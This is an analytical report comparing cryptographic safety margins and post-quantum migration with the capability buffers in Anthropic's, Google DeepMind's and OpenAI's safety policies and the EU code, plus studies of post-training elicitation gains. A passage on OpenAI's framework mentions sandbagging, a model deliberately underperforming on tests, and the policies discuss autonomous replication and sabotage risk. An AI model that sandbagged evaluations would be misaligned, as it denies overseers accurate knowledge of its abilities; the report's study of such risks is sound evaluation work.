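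The companies' plans are some evidence of how serious the findings are. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to migrate their systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to migrate critical systems sooner. That is an expensive step to take for a remote risk, though both companies are also obvious targets for foreign intelligence services and have more reason to hurry than most. Their haste is consistent with the assurance that there is no immediate threat, because by Mosca's inequality a break ten years away is already too close for data that must stay secret for 30 years.

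*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The government and the companies also disagree about how research should continue. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research. For any future work, the agency has proposed requiring security clearances and seeing the findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Limiting who knows of a weakness reduces the risk of a leak, but if a rival laboratory can find it independently, secrecy only gains time, which helps users only if they know what to replace.

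### Spare designs

If users cannot rely on a longer key, they need another algorithm to switch to, preferably one based on different mathematics. Attacks on SHA-1 and related designs prompted NIST to begin looking for a spare hash function in 2007, and it published the result, SHA-3, in 2015. The SHA-2 family has remained secure, so few users have needed the spare.

Post-quantum cryptography is less well protected against such breaks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, so a single discovery could weaken both. NIST already has a signature standard based on hash functions. In March 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, for key exchange, but *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the standard is still unfinished. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key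 systems with diverse designs, even if some are less efficient.

Spares can fail too, as the candidates SIKE and HAWK did. It is better for a candidate to fail during the competition than after ten years of use, but these failures are a reason to have several spares and to let researchers attack them for years before anyone needs them.

### Combining old and new algorithms

A system can also derive its key from two algorithms, so that an attacker has to break both. This adds only one bit of security, because breaking two 128-bit systems takes 2^128 + 2^128 = 2^129 operations. But if one algorithm is broken, the other still provides its full 128 bits.

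In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic, combined with an established elliptic-curve method. So when researchers broke SIKE three years later, recorded traffic from the test was still as secure as ordinary traffic from 2019.

The protection gained by combining algorithms depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. If two algorithms each had an independent 5% chance of breaking during the protection period, the chance of both breaking would be 0.25%. Two lattice systems would not have independent risks. RSA and an elliptic curve would also share a risk, since one quantum computer would break both. An elliptic curve combined with ML-KEM is a better choice for now, although only ML-KEM would still protect the data against a large enough quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.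 Ivezic reports that NIST's transition plan of October 2026 confirms a route to official validation for combined key exchange.

### Systems built for replacement

A spare algorithm is useful only if people can install it. Cryptographers call a system agile if its owner can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". Otto reports that the NSA's December advisory treated replaceability as just as important as strength, because systems bought today may depend on the same cryptography for years.

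Much of the work is finding out which algorithms and equipment are in use. The NSA told operators to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue certificates and identify equipment that they cannot update. Matishak and Martin report that the agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet. Longer keys can therefore still gain time until the equipment is replaced.

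Replacing an algorithm can be quick where updates are automatic. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatically updated devices would get the improvement without doing anything. Replacement has been slow elsewhere, and NIST's deadline for retiring SHA-1 completely is the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang and colleagues announced their attack.

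Agility also creates a risk that old, weak options stay available, which the Logjam attack exploited. Some servers still accepted the 512-bit keys that US export rules had required in the 1990s, because their owners had added stronger options without removing the old ones. An agile system therefore needs a retirement date for each algorithm and someone to remove it.

Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will now replace their cryptography too quickly, with little planning or testing, and take down important systems. Organisations that have already practised replacing an algorithm are less likely to do this. But replacing an algorithm can't protect messages that eavesdroppers have already stored, because those copies are still encrypted with the algorithms the sender originally chose.

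## Margins in company safety policies and the EU code of practice

Anthropic's first frontier safety policy set a numerical margin, much as a key-length recommendation does. The company wanted a warning while its models were still a factor of six below a dangerous level in effective compute. It has since dropped that figure, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI now describe their allowance for later improvement only in words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size.

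### Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It rated its models at the time as AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 would begin when a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when it could complete half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the safeguards in place. To keep that promise, it needed a warning well before a model reached Level 3.

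Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months in case better fine-tuning or tools had made an existing model more capable. The sixfold buffer determined how sensitive the tests had to be.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer means that the tests should detect the first warning signs at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test, at four times as much compute, detects the warning signs at 396 units, still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. With only a fourfold buffer, the warning could have come just below 600 units.

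The whole buffer is 2.6 doublings, or 2.6 bits of key length, and the interval between tests can use up two of them. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that steady rate, the sixfold buffer would last about ten months, and the factor of 1.5 left after a late warning would last a little over two. If progress went twice as fast, both periods would halve. Two months is very little time to build new safeguards, whereas users of 2048-bit RSA have had years of notice.

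Under a separate Anthropic rule, a model counted as Level 3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if somebody could add them with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. These techniques included fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in repeated steps. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to count any dangerous abilities that these techniques could add for under $1 million.

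The 1996 key-length report also used attackers' budgets, but it based them on what hackers, companies and intelligence agencies could spend. Anthropic based its budget on the price of the model. An attacker's funds do not depend on that price, so the 1% is better understood as a definition of "cheap" than as an estimate of what an attacker can afford.

The rule also covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. An enhancement that cost $5 million would not count for the $100 million model. If someone later found a way to do the same for $500,000, the model would meet the definition of Level 3 without any change to its weights. Lenstra and Verheul included a growth rate for this kind of progress in factoring methods. Anthropic had no such rate and relied on the buffer and the three-month retests to catch such progress.

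### Why Anthropic dropped the figures

Version 2.0, from October 2024, removed the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date, and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Testers now had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results.

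Anthropic had already had trouble following its own rule. Its web page on the policy's history lists several lapses from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

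Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. It justified the missing buffer by saying that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement makes a missing buffer less dangerous, because a model is less likely to jump past a threshold between two tests. But it doesn't make up for the weak elicitation, which could have made every result too low.

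The underlying difficulty is that effective compute is hard to convert into test scores. The harmless arithmetic test from the first section has a threshold of 90 right answers. If the score rises by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute, a sixfold buffer equals 26 points and the warning should come at 64. If it rises by 20 points per doubling, the warning should come at 38. If it stays near zero and then jumps, no score would provide enough warning. Anthropic had no formula for this conversion comparable to the one cryptographers use to compare moduli of different lengths.

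Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval for post-training enhancements from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it had still finished one round three days late. A hurried test underestimates what a model can already do, but a longer interval leaves more time for untested improvements. If enhancements arrive at a steady rate, doubling the interval also doubles the allowance needed for them, yet the same revision removed the only numerical allowance.

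The new standard was an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic preferred this to tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or be needlessly strict. The new standard is also much harder to fail. Because the earlier policy specified a sixfold buffer, Anthropic could discover that it had not established one, and outsiders could read about the lapse and judge it.

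The same revision loosened one threshold. Under the first policy, a model that showed early signs of autonomous replication would have needed Level 3 safeguards. From October 2024, this ability was only a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it now believed abilities at that level did not require the stronger safeguards.

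### Headroom without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two things could meet that definition:

- a rise of at least fourfold in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the relevant domains;
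- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

The officer responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise no further testing was necessary.

Anthropic used calendar months because, it explained, it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. Calendar time is a crude substitute, since six months in which nobody finds a better technique count the same as six months in which somebody doubles what a model can do. Lenstra and Verheul also used calendar time, but they attached a growth rate to it. Anthropic's rule had no such rate, so the amount of improvement that six months represented was unknown.

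To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The margin therefore covered expected progress, but not surprising advances or techniques that need large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The policy did not define "surprising", so people who expect different rates of progress will disagree about which advances the margin covered.

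Anthropic said it included "headroom" in case somebody modified a model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it, in the months after testing. It gave no figure and conceded that these effects were very hard to estimate. Testers were to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next comprehensive round of testing. Forecasting only as far as the next round is sensible for a model that stays on Anthropic's computers, but that period is too short for a stolen copy.

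Anthropic partly made up for the missing number by requiring itself to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Uncertainty about elicitation therefore led to stronger safeguards, but only if the people making the judgement admitted it.

Version 2.2 also had something close to an alert threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic would first test whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it couldn't, the company could rule out both of its research thresholds. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model that could complete the tasks needed the full assessment.

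This worked as long as there was a clear gap between the easy test and the real threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Anthropic did not say that the margin was gone, but it could no longer measure one. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety would not rest on the capability judgement alone.

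### Version 3.4 has schedules instead of a margin

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem among developers, and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, contains no numerical margin. It no longer includes the fourfold trigger, the six months of accumulated elicitation, or the rule that an inconclusive assessment counts as a crossed threshold.

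The text still contains many numbers, some of which help define thresholds. For example, Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another test is whether AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. These figures define the point of danger, but the text gives no figure for how far below it a model must be.

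Anthropic also revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. Such thresholds would restore something like the old checkpoint, but version 3.4 doesn't include any.

A reporting schedule has replaced the margin for time. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each model, the report must describe the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is stricter than the 2025 policy in one respect, because Anthropic has to account for an old model even when nothing has triggered a new assessment. However, the text doesn't explicitly require new tests of that model,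 so a report could rely on results that predate the latest elicitation methods.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between scheduled reports when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models in certain areas. Neither rule would clearly apply if somebody found a way to get far more capability out of a model that was already public, and the next scheduled report could be six months away.

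Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer are the first to judge whether the safety argument is good enough. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. Outside review could do for safety arguments what published assumptions did for key lengths, but it is currently optional for most models.

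The policy does use a fixed reference point in one place, as Lenstra and Verheul did with DES in 1982. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would have to recruit if, for instance, only the best AI models of 2023 existed. Similarly, under the original policy, Anthropic would not lower a model's rating merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous. Without such a rule, each new model would seem to add only a little to the risk from the one before, and the threshold would gradually rise.

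### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to have notice before they reached a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute interval was as large as Anthropic's entire buffer. Google DeepMind needed a buffer of more than sixfold to be sure of a warning in time, but it committed only to an adequate one.

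Later versions dropped the fixed intervals and introduced an alert threshold, a test result chosen to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind can test more often or change the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for its "safety buffer". Testers are supposed to give a model suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.

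Of all the companies' rules, this one is closest to a key-length formula, because it ties the margin to a growth rate and a period. Suppose again that the critical level is a score of 90, and that better training and elicitation add four points a month. The alert threshold should then be at most 78 if the company tests every three months, and at most 66 if it tests every six. If progress speeds up to six points a month, the company can lower the three-month threshold to 72, or keep it at 78 and test every two months.

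Google DeepMind publishes no such calculation, so outsiders can't tell what growth rate it assumes or whether it has added a reserve in case that rate is wrong. The approach also protects only until the next test, which is too short if somebody steals the weights.

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of early level, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2025) explains the change in an update to its announcement of the previous version. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these levels goes through proportionate assessment and mitigation, because the risk is already significant though still below the critical level.

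An alert threshold only prompts the company to look more closely, whereas a tracked level can lead to safeguards. The tracked level somewhat resembles NIST's "deprecated" status, which makes users deal with a risk before a ban forces them to. How much time either one gives depends on how far it is from the next stage. If models pass from the tracked level to the critical one within a few months, the lower level gives little extra time. The framework sets no minimum distance between the two.

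The April update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This makes theft of the model weights less likely, which better testing can't do.

### OpenAI treats its results as a minimum

OpenAI began with the shortest interval of the three. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no such figure.

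The second version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model must already have them during development. The lower threshold therefore helps OpenAI prepare for the higher one, but, as with Google DeepMind's tracked levels, nobody has specified how much progress lies between them.

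OpenAI says more clearly than the other two that a test result is only a minimum, because elicitation keeps improving. Its testers try to approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, including through further training and with the refusals largely removed. It also watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as access to fine-tuning or the release of its weights, can require a new review.

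If a model scores 40 and the threshold is 90, OpenAI has to judge whether the true figure might be 45 or 95. It has published no rule for making this judgment, so two teams could both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions. Lenstra and Verheul dealt with similar uncertainty about RSA by adding bits, and NIST did so by setting an end date.

A score may also be too low because a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging among the risks for which it was still developing threat models and tests. An allowance for better prompts and tools would not necessarily cover sandbagging, because a model could hide anything from a small part of an ability to nearly all of it.

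In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to judge its Astra model.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have thus both moved from fixed triggers towards arguments about each model.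 Such an argument can take account of much more than a single ratio can, and it can also include a numerical margin if someone requires one.

### The safety margin in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does require a margin. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A company that signs it must define risk tiers for each serious risk, based on measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

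The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty of three kinds:

- **The source of the risk**, for example because a model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- **The assessment itself**, for example because testers elicited too little, or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards**, for example because somebody gets around them or switches them off.

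These factors correspond closely to parts of a key-length recommendation. Improvement after the assessment corresponds to the growth rate, and weak elicitation to an error in the starting point. The accuracy of past assessments can be used to choose the reserve, but neither NIST's table nor the companies' policies derive a reserve from a record of earlier mistakes.

A company could base its safety margin on the errors in its past forecasts. Suppose that in four assessments it predicted a gain of 5 points before the next test, and the actual gains were 8, 6, 12 and 10. Its worst forecast was 7 points too low, so for the next model it could allow for the expected 5 points plus a reserve of 7. Four cases are few, and a new technique might produce a larger gain than any of them, but other people could at least check the reasoning. This method requires forecasts recorded as numbers, and informal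 forecasts of the kind Anthropic adopted in 2024 do not necessarily leave such a record.

The code supports the margin with other requirements. Testers must use elicitation that is at least as good as the state of the art and matches what realistic attackers could do. Companies must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. For their most capable models, they generally have to update their reports to the EU's AI Office every six months. They must also update them when there is reason to think the earlier justification no longer holds.

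The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so each company proposes its own and justifies it to the AI Office. That is defensible while nobody has a reliable unit for measuring margins, since a single figure for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be arbitrary. But the AI Office has to judge whether a margin is "appropriate" without a table like NIST's to compare it with. The public may not be able to judge, because companies give their full frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary.

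Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. A company that refuses to sign must comply with the Act in another way, but does not necessarily have to use a margin in the form the code sets out.

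The legal margin may also be missing from the policies that people usually read. Anthropic uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the new one depends on legal limits for training computation. One company can therefore apply different thresholds, and perhaps different margins, to the same model.

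### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. One criterion is whether a company explains how its capability assessments account for post-training enhancements. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall comes from things no company had done.

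Stelling and colleagues found that almost all companies failed to set quantitative limits on the risk they would tolerate, which makes it harder to choose a margin. Lenstra and Verheul could start from the protection DES offered in 1982, but a company that hasn't decided how much risk it accepts has no comparable basis for judging whether a twofold or sixfold buffer is enough. However, the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires.

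The table lists the margins in the main versions of the three policies and in the EU code. Each size is the distance to a capability threshold or risk tier.

| Policy | Unit | Size of margin | Retest trigger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute, and share of training cost | Sixfold, and enhancements under 1% of training cost | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | To see warning signs before stronger safeguards are needed |
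| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute and calendar time | "Headroom", no figure | Fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated elicitation | Modification or theft in the months after testing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | Too early to specify tests in detail |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute and calendar time | "Safety buffer", no figure | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | To have notice before a threshold |
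| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Test results | "Safety buffer", no figure | No fixed interval; more frequent if progress speeds up | A model may reach the threshold before the next test |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute | No figure | More than a twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | To catch any significant change in capability |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | No figure; results count as a minimum | Significant changes to a model or its use, and new elicitation methods as needed | Elicitation keeps improving |
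| EU code, 2025 | Chosen by the company | "Appropriate", no figure | Generally every six months for the most capable models, or when the justification weakens | Later capability gains, weak elicitation, past errors and failing safeguards |

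## How much AI models have gained after their first tests

To quantify its "headroom", a company would have to know how much a finished model can still gain from better elicitation, and how quickly. Researchers have measured the size of these gains many times since 2023, but they have hardly measured the speed, which a forecast like Lenstra and Verheul's also requires.

### Gains measured in training compute

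Five extra points on a mathematics test may be much harder to get than five extra points on a general-knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the improvement from each technique into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, if a model taught to use a web browser scores as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain from the browser is 5.

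Davidson and colleagues used scores from other researchers' papers rather than running their own experiments, so they could usually calculate only a minimum for each gain. For instance, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

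Sometimes they could estimate the gain itself. One group of researchers had found a better way to train a model that checks answers to mathematics problems, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. Using 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each additional point requires multiplying compute by the same factor, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

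The table gives some of their results.

| Type of technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a checking model choose | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
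| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were more than fivefold, so a single technique could use up most of a buffer like Anthropic's sixfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. 1% of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, not counting the researchers' work.

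The largest gains are the least trustworthy. A technique's compute-equivalent gain can be huge simply because extra training compute barely helps on the chosen test, so matching the technique would take an enormous amount of it. One curve that Davidson and colleagues fitted produced a gain of 1.2 million, and they conceded that some of their estimates were implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well.

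Multiplying the gains from different techniques is also unreliable. Two techniques with gains of 5 and 20 would have a combined gain of 100 if neither affected the other, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns and had too little data to measure them. They expected further techniques to appear and recommended a safety buffer, such as a lower success rate for counting a model as able to do a task. They did not say how large the buffer should be.

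In late 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which uses more computation to work through a question before it answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates the gain from this kind of reasoning at about 10 on three mathematics and science tests, which is about as high as the earlier estimate in the same unit.

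### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024 METR measured such gains directly on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and rough numerical estimates. A model attempted each task as an agent, meaning that scaffolding let it act repeatedly, for instance by running a command and reading the result.

METR first compared versions of GPT-4 using the simplest scaffolding. The raw model, before OpenAI's further training, completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, after that training, completed 30%. METR got about as large a gain by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-4.

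METR then kept the June version but added tools and better prompts. In the final setup, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

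METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve a model dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain". The successive scaffolds roughly followed METR's progress over the previous year, so the result implies a gain of about 8 points a year on an unchanged model. This estimate comes from one team and one model, and the true rate may be zero.

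METR gave several reasons why its figures could be too high. It chose tasks at a difficulty where these agents were likely to differ. For some groups of tasks, it first tried a similar agent and dropped the group if that agent never succeeded. It also spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, so the 5% was probably too low and the gain from OpenAI's training too large.

They could also be too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have done less to improve those, which would leave more easy gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left out several obvious techniques. These reasons apply mostly to the 8 points. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them without restrictions, so 8 points is probably an underestimate for a stolen model.

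The scaffolding could also lower a score. With the same model, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. A tester who picks a poor program underestimates the model from the start, and applying an accurate growth rate to that score would not correct the error.

### The adjustment in METR's example protocol

METR ran the experiment to support an example protocol for testing whether a model is dangerously autonomous. In the protocol, METR (2024) sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with tasks at each level taking four times as long as those at the level below. The tester adds up the model's success rates on all levels to get L, and the model's horizon is 4^L / 60 hours. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the first five levels, and on none above them, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

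The developer should then raise this score to allow for possible later improvements, such as a larger training run or some months of better elicitation, and compare the result with its thresholds. METR suggested no figure for this adjustment but referred readers to its experiment, which it said elsewhere could support "very approximate estimates".

The protocol contains one numerical bound, which METR called very conservative. METR thought that releasing a model with a horizon below one hour, or even scaling it up fourfold, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The bound is of little use for today's leading models, which would almost certainly score above an hour.

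In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) proposed a way to include some future gains in the score. If a model fails only because of a software bug or a formatting mistake, the testers fix the problem and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. They leave a failure in the score if they tried to fix it on practice tasks and could not. The testers also state that any margin they used is large enough. Ideally, somebody later compares the testers' projection with the model's actual performance, but METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

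### Larger budgets for the same model

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. In METR's experiment, the success rate had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have added little. Two years later, the best models kept improving beyond that point.

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported tests with much larger token budgets, run with the security company Irregular. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of its private cybersecurity tasks for the first time. Models released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. An attempt with the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a well-funded attacker could easily pay for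 many attempts.

AISI later expressed the gain as a time horizon, which here means the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rises from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. The horizon became about six times as long with 20 times as many tokens and no change to the model's weights.

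*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects, using six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The baseline was each run's score when it had used up a typical published budget.

| Test | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
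|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small because their typical budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gain therefore depends heavily on how small the first budget was, and a company that starts with a large one needs a smaller allowance for later gains. In medicine, however, more than 600 times the typical budget made almost no difference.

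Some of these gains are uncertain or would be hard to obtain in practice. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and its 11-point margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a run as successful if any was right. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 to 15.5 points.

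A user who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones would benefit less. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cyberattacker usually can, because a successful break-in is obvious. Checking an answer about a biology experiment might take weeks in a laboratory. An allowance based on cyber tests could therefore be too large for biological weapons, though these studies did not measure a gain from larger budgets on biological tasks.

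### Better scaffolding and further training

Scaffolding alone can make a large difference to a model's score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. This 29-point gain is much larger than METR's 8 points, partly because the builders of the better scaffold tailored it to this kind of problem and often gave the model more computation.

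Such gains may not last as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best agents on SWE-bench with the best models in a basic scaffold. The gap was largest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and it has since shown signs of closing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolding had become less important, whether the test had become too easy, or whether scaffold builders needed time to catch up with new models. On AISI's cyber tests, better access to tools consistently improved results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

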